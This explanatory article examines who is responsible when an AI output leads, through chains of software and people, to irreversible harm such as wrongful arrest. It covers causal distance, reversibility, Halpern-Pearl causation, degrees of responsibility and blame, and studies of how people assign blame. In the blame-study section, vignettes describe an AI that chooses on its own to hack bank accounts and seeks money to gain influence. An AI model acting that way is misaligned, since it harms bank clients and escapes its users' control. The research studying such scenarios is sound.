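# Responsibility and human control when an AI output causes irreversible harm through a chain of automated systems

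## What does it mean for a model's output to be distant from a harm?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to a serious harm, courts, engineers and philosophers ask who is responsible. An AI model seldom injures anyone by itself. It produces a score, a label or a suggested action, which other programs and people then filter, pass on and act on. Armed forces use such systems to choose targets, police forces use them to decide whom to arrest, and companies use them to edit files and databases. If the outcome is a death, a detention or a loss that nobody can undo, it matters how far back in the chain responsibility reaches and at what point a person should have had the power to stop it. A common intuition is that those who contributed early are less responsible because they were more distant from the harm. Whether that is right depends on how distance is measured.

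### One chain, link by link

In an invented case from a city's bail office, a court clerk types one wrong digit into a case number on Monday afternoon, and a missed appointment is added to the record of a man who has never missed one. At two on Tuesday morning, a model that estimates how likely he is to abscond processes the record, and his score rises from 0.22 to 0.81. A filter, a few lines of ordinary code, forwards every score above 0.75 to a duty officer with the recommendation "arrest" and discards the rest. At 9:40 the officer sees the man's name, the score, the recommendation and two buttons, and she approves. A patrol picks him up at seven that evening. He spends nine days in a cell before his lawyer gets a hearing and produces the sign-in sheet from the court's file.

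This is a *chain*, an ordered series of systems and people through which a model's output leads to an action in the world. A *link* is one system or person in the chain that receives something and either stops it or passes it on, sometimes changed. The filter and the officer are links, and the patrol, which turns her approval into an arrest, counts as the last one. The officer's screen is an *approval step*, a point where a person must accept a recommendation before the chain continues.

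The *output* is the 0.81. European law uses the word broadly, and the definition of an AI system reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) covers "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a star in decisions\* and actions\* to distinguish a machine's outputs from what people decide and do. It also includes omissions\*, where a system produces nothing. If the model had crashed on the record of a man who really was about to flee, no officer would have seen his name, and the missing output would also have had consequences.

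### Four ways to measure the distance

The distance between the model's score of 0.81 and the cell can be measured in four ways. The first is the number of links, which is three (the filter, the officer and the patrol). The second is the time up to the arrest, which was seventeen hours. The third is the number of independent human decisions, which is at most one. The patrol had its orders, and the officer's decision was independent only to the extent that she had grounds for it besides the score, and her screen showed none. The fourth is the number of real chances to stop the harm, meaning points at which a person or program has the information, time and authority to halt the chain. There was one such point, when the officer could have opened the court's file, if her workload left her time.

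In this case the four counts are all fairly small, but they can differ widely from one another, as two shorter chains show. In one, a model at a storage company marks a customer's photo archive as a duplicate. The mark passes through a scheduler, a permissions check, a batching script and a deletion program in four seconds. None of these programs compares the archive with the one it supposedly duplicates, no person sees any of this, and the company keeps no backup. In the other chain, a model labels a harmless growth on a kidney as cancer. One surgeon receives the label and removes the kidney six weeks later. During those weeks a biopsy and a second scan come back, and either would have shown the mistake to a surgeon who looked.

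| | Arrest | Deleted archive | Kidney operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links after the output | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Time until the harm | 17 hours | 4 seconds | 6 weeks |
| Independent human decisions | 1 at most | 0 | 1 |
| Real chances to stop it | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The deletion is four times as many links away from the model as the operation is, but it is nearer by every other measure. It is also easy to lengthen a chain without making it safer. If the company holds the deletion in a queue for thirty days and tells nobody, the delay is longer but there is still no chance for anyone to stop it. If three managers must sign, and each sees only the signature before theirs, there are three human decisions on paper, but arguably none is independent.

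An output's *causal distance* from a harm depends on the links and time between the two, and on the real opportunities that remain to stop the harm. Those opportunities deserve the most weight, and extra links and time matter mainly because they might provide more of them.

Extra links in the chain can even make an error worse. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) post *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) warns that a single error can compound or cascade when several decision-support systems build on one another. A later system may treat an earlier system's uncertain output as fact.

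A human decision between the output and the harm does not necessarily break the causal connection either. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes harm to which a system leads "directly or indirectly". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on when providers must report such incidents, gives examples in which the harm follows from someone else's decision, such as when a physician relies on a wrong image analysis or a lender refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score. The draft's test is whether the harm, in its concrete form, would have happened without the malfunction. The draft excludes incidents that stem from a user's own unexpected errors, and a duty to report is much lighter than a duty to pay. Still, on this approach the bail officer's click would not by itself make the score irrelevant. Formal measures exist for the separate question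 of how much the score contributed.

### Harm that nobody can take back

An *irreversible harm* is one that no later correction can undo. Death is the clearest example. Detention is a less obvious one because the person can be released, but neither release nor compensation gives back the lost time. Data loss is irreversible only if nobody kept a copy.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint on software that changes files and databases, sets three conditions for exact restoration: somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full; the party that acted must already be able to write that state back without another person's help; and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A deleted file with a good backup can meet all three, but an email that sends a patient's records to a stranger fails the third, even with backups, because the stranger has read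 it.

One scheme sorts actions into five classes by how reversible their effects are. R0 covers actions that only read, and R1 covers those a party can undo exactly. R2 covers those it can compensate for, leaving a small remainder that it accepts. Destructive operations inside a closed system are R3 by default. R4 covers deliberate disclosure to outsiders and anything the classifier does not recognise. The boundaries are hard to draw in practice. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. His ratings matched the draft classification for 75 tools and were higher, meaning less reversible, for 67 of the others.

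Restoring a backup can also do damage. In the file experiments, restoring the saved version brought back the original bytes and erased whatever a colleague had written in the meantime. A database restored to its state before the mistake could likewise be missing a row that somebody had since added. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) separates effects into reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible, and argues that undoing has to be judged by consequences, because reverting a local file does not retract a release that has already gone out.

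European law applies a broader idea of irreversible harm than an engineer might. Article 7 of the AI Act lists what the Commission must weigh before it adds a use of AI to the high-risk list, and reversibility is among the criteria. Under that article, outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. Nine days of wrongful detention would therefore not count as easily reversible, whatever happened at the hearing. For critical infrastructure, the Commission's draft treats a disruption as irreversible if it destroys essential records that nobody can reliably restore, or disables a power substation that could be replaced only after people had waited years.

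The *last reversible moment*, the latest point at which anyone can still prevent the harm or undo it completely, is therefore especially important. *Revisable by Design* (2026) states the underlying idea as a proposition about software agents: once an agent has executed an action that has no exact inverse, no algorithm can avoid the resulting loss. The proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, but the result is still useful. It implies that a check after the last reversible moment adds no further chance to prevent the harm or undo it completely, even if the check finds the error every time.

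The last moment to prevent a harm depends on the kind of harm. A death has only one such moment, but a detention can have several. In the bail case, the chance to prevent the detention altogether passed at seven on Tuesday evening, but each further day in the cell could still have been prevented, and a hearing on Thursday would have saved him most of the nine days. The storage company could move its last moment from four seconds to thirty days by keeping a backup for a month, without changing any link in the chain. If nobody can move the moment, the remaining option is to check more carefully before it, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* concludes that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it justifies beforehand.

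### Systems that advise and systems that act

The bail model is part of a *decision-support system*, which is software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe the path from such systems to harm as indirect. If a decision-support system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, harm follows only when a person accepts the mistake and acts on it. An autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake will attack the civilian unless something intervenes.

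The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that, after a person activates them, select targets and apply force without further human intervention. A sensor reading that fits a general target profile triggers the strike, so the user does not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when. A landmine works this way, so an autonomous weapon does not require AI. The paper does not cover decision-support tools.

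The distinction between a system that advises a person and one that acts on its own is clear on paper, but in use it can depend on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to fire on a selected target, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages the target independently. The bail office could make a similar change in an afternoon by sending the filter's results straight to the patrol. The same model would still output 0.81, but the only real chance to stop the arrest would be gone.

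An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by calling tools and taking several steps without approval for each. It differs from the bail model, which returns a number, and from a landmine, which does the one thing its makers built it to do. An agent with the goal of bringing in people who skip appointments might search the court's records, draft the warrant and message the patrol, choosing the steps as it went. Much of the chain would then lie inside one system, and anyone who wanted to count the links would first have to find out what the agent had done.

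### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue about who was responsible for the nine days may be using "responsible" in different senses. Porter and colleagues separate four, adapting a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on civilian harm and military teams that include AI, lists much the same senses as questions: what made this happen, whose duty was it to do something, who is answerable, and who is liable?

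*Causal responsibility* belongs to anything that was a cause of the harm, even a minor one such as the clerk's wrong digit. *Role responsibility* consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, and the officer had a duty to check a name before she approved an arrest. Porter and colleagues add that such a duty should be achievable in practice. If the officer had forty seconds for each name, the fault lies at least partly with whoever designed her job.

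*Moral responsibility* requires that the person was a cause of the harm, could have chosen otherwise, and was in a position to foresee what would follow. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of some duty or standard of care. If the head of the bail office had read an audit that found errors in one record out of fifty and had switched the filter on anyway, she would probably meet every condition. *Legal responsibility* means liability to a sanction, such as a court order that the city compensate the man. In a negligence claim, he would have to show that the city owed him a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused his detention, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty.

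On this scheme, causing a harm is necessary for moral and legal responsibility but never sufficient. The clerk may deserve little blame for one mistake in a long afternoon. The model can be a cause and can have a task, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. They also warn against assigning responsibility only to the last person in the chain. Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. They write that the safety driver was negligent, but that she alone bore criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures earlier in the chain.

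A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He was writing about machines that their makers and operators cannot predict or control because the machines learn from experience.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies produced such gaps long before learning machines did, whenever so many people contributed to an outcome that each had a fair excuse. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the concept defective as it stands and proposes splitting it into cases where it is hard to identify who is to blame and cases where control is in the wrong place. The bail office could create a gap with one well-meant rule. Suppose it requires two officers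 to review each name in turn, and drops the name only if both refuse. This doubles the number of human decisions, but neither officer can now prevent an arrest alone, so if both approve, neither is responsible in the counterfactual sense that *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses to define a gap.

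## How much did an early output contribute to the harm?

Lawyers usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. A *but-for cause* is something without which the harm would not have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the but-for test as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

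The but-for test is easy to apply in the bail case. If the clerk had typed the right digit, the score would have stayed at 0.22, the filter would have discarded it and the man would have spent the week at home. The arrest also required the score, the officer's approval and the patrol's drive to his door. All of these are but-for causes, and the test treats the clerk's error on Monday the same as the patrol's drive on Tuesday evening, because it doesn't consider how far a cause is from the harm.

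### Where the but-for test fails

The answer depends on what one imagines in place of the early output. The filter forwards everything above 0.75, so the score of 0.81 made all the difference compared with 0.22 but none compared with 0.76. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same vagueness with a sailor who drowns after someone has destroyed the ship's life preserver. One could imagine that, without that act, the life preserver would have been hanging on its hook, or that heavy seas would already have wrecked it. There is also a problem of proof, since nobody knows whether the crew would have thrown it in time. In a chain with an approval step, the hard question of this kind is usually what a person would have done without the output, such as whether an officer who had never seen the score would have ordered the arrest on the record alone.

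The but-for test gives plainly wrong answers when two causes are each enough. Suppose the bail office buys models from two vendors, both models flag the man, and either flag alone would have led to his arrest. Neither flag is a but-for cause, because removing it would not have prevented the arrest, and each vendor can blame the other. The standard legal example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either would have done so alone. Courts hold both people who set the fires liable if each was culpable and did enough to cause the harm alone.

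In other cases, one cause produces the harm before another can, which philosophers call *pre-emption*. Suppose a second office had made the same mistake about the man and signed its own warrant, which would have reached the patrol on Wednesday. He would have been jailed either way, but the score clearly caused him to be jailed on Tuesday. One solution is to describe the harm more narrowly, as this arrest, at this hour, in this manner. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents seems to take a similar approach in its question about the harm "in its concrete form". This works for the late warrant, because without the score the Tuesday arrest would not have happened. But a narrower description also makes more things count as causes, including whoever painted the patrol car if the description covers the car's colour.

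The but-for test counts far too many omissions as causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses Billy, a sick boy in a hospital with a hundred doctors. The doctor assigned to him forgot to give him his medicine. Any of the other ninety-nine could have given it, so Billy's continued illness also depends on each of their omissions. In the same way, the officer did not open the court's file, but neither did her colleagues or the mayor. Anglo-American courts mostly avoid this problem by asking who had a duty to act. Someone who merely fails to prevent a harm is usually not liable unless they had a special status, had undertaken to help or had created the danger. This is a sensible way to narrow the list, but it relies on a rule about duties rather than on the but-for test.

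### Changing one fact while others stay fixed

The best-known attempt at a repair is *Causes and Explanations*, by the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl. It describes a situation with a list of variables, each standing for one fact, and a set of equations for how each fact depends on the others. To find out what would have happened if the model had not flagged the man, one sets the variable for the flag to "no flag", leaves every other equation unchanged and works out the result.

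On their account, an event is an *actual cause* of a harm if three conditions hold. First, the event and the harm must both have happened. Second, there must be some way of fixing other facts so that changing the event changes the outcome. Third, the cause must include nothing superfluous, so even if dropping a match caused a forest fire, dropping a match and sneezing would not count as the cause. Nearly all the difficulty is in the second condition, because someone has to decide which other facts may be fixed, and at what values.

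Halpern and Pearl's original test for causation allowed us to imagine, within limits, that other facts were different. In the case of the two vendors, the first model's flag would have been decisive if the second model had not flagged the man, and vice versa, so both flags are causes. Without the limits, the late warrant would also count as a cause, because it would have been decisive if the score had been low. Roughly, the imagined change must not interfere with the process that actually led to the harm.

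Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a simpler rule, under which one may hold other facts fixed only at the values they actually had. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because removing it would not save the bottle, whichever actual facts we hold fixed. For the man with two warrants, the fact to hold fixed is that the patrol never acted on the second one.

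That argument needs evidence about which warrant the patrol acted on. Halpern and Pearl point out that a model can distinguish a cause from a pre-empted alternative only if some variable would have differed depending on which one caused the outcome. They compare this to a murder trial in which the side where the bullet entered shows who fired the fatal shot. In an automated chain, such evidence is usually a log entry. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes tracing who actually caused an outcome across chains of software agents as a largely open problem.

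The versions disagree about cases like the two vendors. Under the 2015 version, the two flags together are the cause, and each flag is only "part of a cause". Halpern works through a variant in which company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are but-for causes. If 50 is enough, each company is a cause under the older versions and part of a cause under the 2015 version. If it takes 80, A is the only cause under the 2015 version, while B's status under the older versions depends on whether A could have dumped some intermediate amount instead. A risk score that adds up points from several databases has the same structure, so whether a small early contribution counts as a cause of the final flag could therefore depend on which version one uses.

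Researchers have not settled on a definition of actual causation. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account and arrives at twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest. For a simple chain, the dispute makes little difference. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition, so the clerk's digit and the model's score are causes under each of them.

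In more complicated chains, anyone who wants to blame an early output for a harm has to check whether the output itself caused the harm, because each step can cause the next without the first causing the last. Halpern and Pearl return to the example of Billy in hospital, but now one dose of his medicine cures and two doses kill. Monday's doctor treats him, so Tuesday's doctor does not. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's omission, and Tuesday's omission is a cause of Billy's being alive. But Monday's treatment is not a cause of his being alive, since without it he would have been ill for longer and still survived.

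### The degree of responsibility

All of these definitions are all-or-nothing. In an election that Mr B wins by eleven votes to none, each of the eleven voters is a cause of his victory, exactly as each of his six voters would be if he won by six to five. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted to capture the difference. Building on the original Halpern–Pearl definition, they set the *degree of responsibility* of a cause at

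1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the cause became decisive. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. At six to five every vote for Mr B is already decisive, so k is 0 and each voter has degree 1. At eleven to none, five other people would have to switch before any single vote mattered, and each voter has degree 1/6.

Suppose that a strike on a house needs three things: a wrong record (say, one that still lists the house as the address of a fighter who moved away a year ago), a targeting model's nomination of the house, and an officer's approval. If any one of them had been missing, the house would still be standing. So k is 0 for each, and all three have degree 1.

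If the army adds a relay, a program that forwards every nomination to the officer's screen, these numbers stay the same. The relay also has degree 1, because without its message the officer would have had nothing to approve. The same would be true of each relay if there were twenty in a row. The degrees add up to 4 with one relay and 23 with twenty, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

Duplication does lower the degree of responsibility. If two systems nominate the house independently and either nomination is enough, each becomes decisive only when the other is removed, so each has degree 1/2. With five such systems, each nomination would have degree 1/5. The officer's approval stays at 1 because the harm still depends on it. If the two systems drew on the same outdated record, the record also stays at 1, because correcting it would have stopped both nominations. The earliest element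 in the chain then has twice the degree of the nominations that followed it, which is hard to reconcile with the intuition that responsibility fades with distance.

The measure also removes the gap that the bail office's two-officer rule created, under which an arrest goes ahead unless both officers refuse. If both approve, each has degree 1/2. If the office required both to approve, each would have degree 1.

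Degrees of responsibility are harder to assign when one output pre-empts another. Suppose a program acts on the first nomination it receives and drops the second as a duplicate. The dropped nomination has degree 0. The first has degree 1 if we may imagine the program ignoring the second even if the first had never arrived, and 1/2 if we rule that out as unreasonable. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity in their example of Suzy's rock hitting a bottle before Billy's, where Suzy's degree depends on whether we may imagine Billy missing even though his aim is accurate.

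A low degree of responsibility is not an excuse, though it is easy to misread as one. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers could use the degree to measure fault tolerance, because a system will survive the failure of a few components if none of them has a high degree of responsibility for its working. When nobody wants the outcome, the same redundancy makes it harder to prevent. If ten systems nominate the house and each has degree 1/10, the strike would have gone ahead even if any nine of them had not nominated it. If an army bought more nominating systems, each vendor's degree would fall, but the army would probably hit more wrong houses.

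For the same reason, a party's degree of responsibility cannot be used as its share of the damages. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same time. Each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but if Billy has no money, American tort law can let the owner recover the full $100 from Suzy.

The exact values deserve little weight, since Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives, such as 1/2ᵏ, which would give each of five redundant nominations 1/16 instead of 1/5. He also cites some evidence that people assign responsibility in roughly this way, though they seem to consider other things as well. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI both intended a harm, participants attributed more of it to the human, even when the human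 was further back in the chain.

### What the developer believed beforehand

So far the calculation has used facts that nobody may have known at the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate *degree of blame*. One lists the situations that a person considered possible before acting, works out the degree of responsibility that the act would have in each, and takes the average, weighted by how likely the person thought each situation was:

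blame = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1, and the other nine have 0. Because none of them knows who has the live bullet, each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

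For example, a developer might release a model that matches names to addresses, meant for a parcel company. She thinks there is a 5% chance that an army will use it to find targets and, if one does, a 20% chance that a wrong match will lead to a strike on the wrong house. The release is decisive in every situation where that happens, so it counts as 1, and her degree of blame is 0.05 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.01. If she believed that a second system would have nominated the same house anyway in half of those situations, the release would count as 0.5 in that half, and her degree of blame would fall to 0.05 × 0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0075.

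A lawyer for the victims would ask what the developer ought to have believed. Suppose an order from the defence ministry had sat unread in her inbox for a month. If she had read it, she would have put the chance of military use at 90%, and relative to that belief her degree of blame is 0.18. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who did not know that a drug was dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. His degree of blame for a patient's death is 0 relative to his actual beliefs, but high relative to the beliefs he would have had if he had read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. The definition works with either set of beliefs, and they leave the choice to the courts. One can also use what the person believes afterwards. Once the developer has learned exactly how the strike came about, her degree of blame equals her degree of responsibility, which is 1.

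The same release therefore gets a blame score of 0.01, 0.18 or 1, depending on whose beliefs one uses and when they held them. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated all three as relevant. If only actual beliefs counted, a vendor could keep its score low by never asking customers what they do with the product. "Blame" is also narrower here than in ordinary speech, because it deliberately leaves out what the person intended and what else they could have done. Chockler and Halpern accept that both are necessary for a moral judgement.

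### How many errors get through

Estimates of whether an early mistake will lead to harm should depend on how often later steps in the chain stop mistakes. The law sometimes uses probabilities of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a "lost chance" approach, which courts in effect adopt when they cannot prove what would have happened otherwise. Under this approach, it is enough that the harm would not have had the same chance of occurring without the act. In computer science, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds degrees of responsibility to a formal logic for systems in which several agents act and outcomes are uncertain.

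For a chain the basic calculation is short. A link's *pass rate* is the probability that it hands on a wrong output without correcting it. If the links make their mistakes independently of one another, the pass rate of the whole chain is the product of theirs. Three links that each pass 90% of errors transmit

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or 73% of them. If one of the three becomes a real check and passes only 20%, the chain transmits

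0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162

or 16%. Out of a thousand wrong outputs, 729 end in harm in the first chain and 162 in the second. It makes no difference to the total which of the three links is the real check, provided that it comes before the last reversible moment.

A link that cannot stop an error has a pass rate of 1, so multiplying by it leaves the chain's overall pass rate unchanged. In the case of the deleted archive, this was true of all four programs that came after the model, so every such mistake would end in a deletion. The four programs did not reduce the contribution of the model's output. Weak checks do help, but each one helps only a little. It would take sixteen links with a pass rate of 0.9 to stop as many errors as a single link with a pass rate of 0.2.

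Assuming that the links catch errors independently overstates how many errors the chain stops. Suppose that of a thousand wrong outputs, a hundred contain a slip that anyone would catch and the other nine hundred look normal. Each link, tested separately on all thousand, would stop the same hundred and have a pass rate of 0.9. When the links are in a row, the first stops the hundred and the others stop nothing more, so the chain transmits 90% of the errors instead of the 73% expected if the links were independent. Links that rely on the same information are likely to miss the same errors. For instance, an officer who sees only the model's score can hardly catch an error that doesn't show in the score.

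The check in the better chain prevents 567 harms, but it does not lower the early output's degree of responsibility when an error still gets through. In each of those 162 cases, the early output remains a but-for cause of the harm, with degree 1. The check does, however, reduce blame. If a developer knows the pass rates, and a wrong output that gets through is always decisive, her expected responsibility for each wrong output is 0.16 with the real check and 0.73 without it. Developers therefore have a reason to find out how well the later links work. A developer who assumes that the approval step passes 20% of errors, when it actually passes 90%, underestimates the harm by a factor of 4.5.

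Sometimes the harm might have happened without the chain. Chockler and Halpern describe a case in which Joe's use of insecticide raises his neighbours' chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and his neighbour Glenn catches one. Two of every three colds among people in Glenn's position would have occurred anyway, so the probability that the spraying made the difference is 1/3. If the cold cost Glenn $300, damages would be $100 on this calculation. Similarly, if a wrong flag raises someone's chance of wrongful arrest from 2% to 3% and the arrest happens, the probability that the flag made the difference is also 1/3, assuming that such a flag never prevents an arrest.

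### Choices that come before the arithmetic

All of these numbers depend on how someone describes the chain. Halpern and Pearl accept that an event can be a cause in one model and not in another that is almost the same. They regard this as a merit because it moves the argument to whether the model fits the world, which people in court argue about anyway. But it gives a good deal of power to whoever chooses the variables. Suppose the vendor of the bail model draws a diagram with the record, the score, the approval and the arrest. The head of the office set the filter's threshold at 0.75, but her decision is not a cause in this diagram because no variable represents it. If the vendor adds one, her decision has degree 1, since a threshold of 0.85 would have kept the man out of his cell.

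The choice of variables in a causal model can also affect what counts as a cause. Halpern discusses a railway switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left before the two tracks rejoin. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival if one variable records which track it took, but it is a cause if each track has its own variable. The same problem arises when a program assigns names to one of two equally trusting officers.

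Halpern's remedy is to rank situations by how *normal* they are and ignore any imagined change that leads to a situation less normal than the real one. This rules out the ninety-nine doctors as causes, since doctors do not normally treat patients assigned to someone else, and keeps the one who forgot. He can also use the ranking to represent the legal idea of an intervening cause, which is a later act, such as a malicious one, that may relieve an earlier party of liability. He concedes that modellers have enough freedom in choosing the ranking to make any causal claim come out false.

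"Normal" can mean what usually happens, what morality requires or what a convention prescribes, and in an office these can conflict. The bail office's rules might tell officers to open the court's file before every arrest, while in practice nobody does. The officer's failure to open the file was a cause of the nine days if the rules define what is normal, but not if usual practice does. Judging by usual practice would therefore protect everyone who shares a habit of neglect. That is a strong reason to prefer the written rule, but it is a moral reason and can't be derived from an equation.

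A pass rate also doesn't show who had a duty to do better. An officer with forty seconds to check each name and an officer with ten minutes may both let through nine errors in ten, so they count equally in the product of the pass rates. That product also leaves out the manager who set the forty-second limit.

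## Does distance from a harm change how people act and whom they blame?

The but-for test treats early and late causes alike, but in psychology experiments people usually rate the later act in a chain of events as more of a cause than the earlier one. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* mentions an experiment in which this preference almost vanished when the earlier person had broken a norm and the later one had not. These intuitions matter because jurors and officials bring them to real cases. People inside the chain have them too, and someone who feels far from a harm may do less to prevent it.

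### One bank hack in several versions

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado ran that paper's five studies to learn what happens to the preference for the later act when one of the parties is an AI. They paid people in the UK and the US to read a story online in which a man asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly" without saying how. The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions. Readers then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen them. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

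In the first study, 50 readers rated the AI 80.4 on average as a cause and Brown 42.2. The AI was both the last link in the chain and the one that chose the crime, so this result can't show whether its closeness to the harm or its wrongdoing raised its rating. The second study separated the two with a version, read by about 54 people, in which Brown told the AI to get the money by breaking into the accounts. The AI was still the last link, but Brown now got 82 and the AI 62.2. These readers thought the losses were about as unlikely without Brown as without the AI, so they were not simply applying a but-for test. In another version, the AI also chose the goal, because it wanted money to gain influence, and the ratings were nearly the same as when it chose only the means.

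A third study, with 160 new readers, swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The average ratings as a cause were:

| Story | Brown | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| Brown tells the AI to hack | 82 | 62 |
| AI asks for money, Brown chooses to hack | 93 | 27 |
| AI tells Brown to hack | 84 | 56 |

Readers gave the higher rating to whoever chose to hack when the instruction was vague, and to Brown when it was explicit, whichever end of the chain Brown was at. They also seem to have judged the human more severely for the same conduct, since Brown scored 51 for merely asking for money and the AI scored 27. Carro and Lagnado suggest that readers thought an AI under instructions had little freedom to refuse, whereas a person could have said no, but they did not measure perceived control directly. In *Who's to Blame?*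 (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), participants instead blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, whether it was a human or a machine.

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer had skipped proper security tests, and Brown had asked only for money and then gone grocery shopping while the AI worked. Readers rated the developer 82 as a cause, the AI 73 and Brown 38. In the other, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had released the AI despite discovering in testing that it could suggest attacks on banks. Readers rated Brown 86, the developer 78 and the AI 54. They therefore saw the company as a cause even though it had acted before Brown used the AI. But the developer had done something wrong in both versions, so it is hard to know whether people would blame a company merely for building the system.

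Carro and Lagnado also conclude that adding the developer took responsibility away from the user, Brown, because he had scored 51 in the matching story without a developer. But only that matching story said that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, so the comparison doesn't show that the developer caused the whole difference. In the first study, which mentioned neither a campaign nor a developer, he scored 42. Compared with that score, the developer may have lowered his rating by only about four points, although his shopping trip could have raised it and hidden a larger effect.

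The last study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, readers rated the tool 78, the model 69 and Brown 25, well below his 42 in the first study, although he had done nothing different. An extra relay leaves everyone's degree of responsibility unchanged on Chockler and Halpern's measure, so these readers were not judging by that measure. A police force that had given its software a vague goal might look less responsible simply because its lawyer described the software as more components. This would probably not help someone who had ordered the harm outright, since Brown's rating did not fall when he had told the AI to hack.

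### Blame further up the chain

Real chains usually include more people than Brown's. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes two experiments with 780 people, part of a set of studies with 3,700. Participants read about a hospital's AI triage system that misclassified a patient, who died as a result. They then judged the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

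In the first experiment, the nurse had to authorise each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running, depending on the version. Readers rated the AI the same in all three versions. Their ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board changed only when the nurse had no control. Whether the nurse authorised decisions or only supervised them made little difference to readers' ratings, though scholars and regulators put a good deal of weight on that distinction.

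The second experiment also varied whether the hospital's system met the "track and trace" conditions for meaningful human control, which are that it responds to the right human reasons and that someone who understands it takes responsibility for it. When the system failed these conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but did not blame the nurse, who was closest to the patient, any less. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the otherwise unexplained variation in blame ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board.

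Meier and colleagues, by contrast, found that the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. People therefore seem to treat blame as a fixed sum in some cases but not in others. This matters to a nurse or bail officer who hopes that evidence of a badly designed system will reduce the blame she receives.

In all of these stories the reader knows who did what. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where this was unclear. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, with no sign of which member was at fault. They held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible (out of 100) when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The pattern held across four studies with about 1,800 people, even when participants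 imagined being the human. Participants thought the AI was less autonomous, and this statistically explained part of the difference. However, all four studies used bank loans, and participants faced no consequences for accepting blame in an imaginary case.

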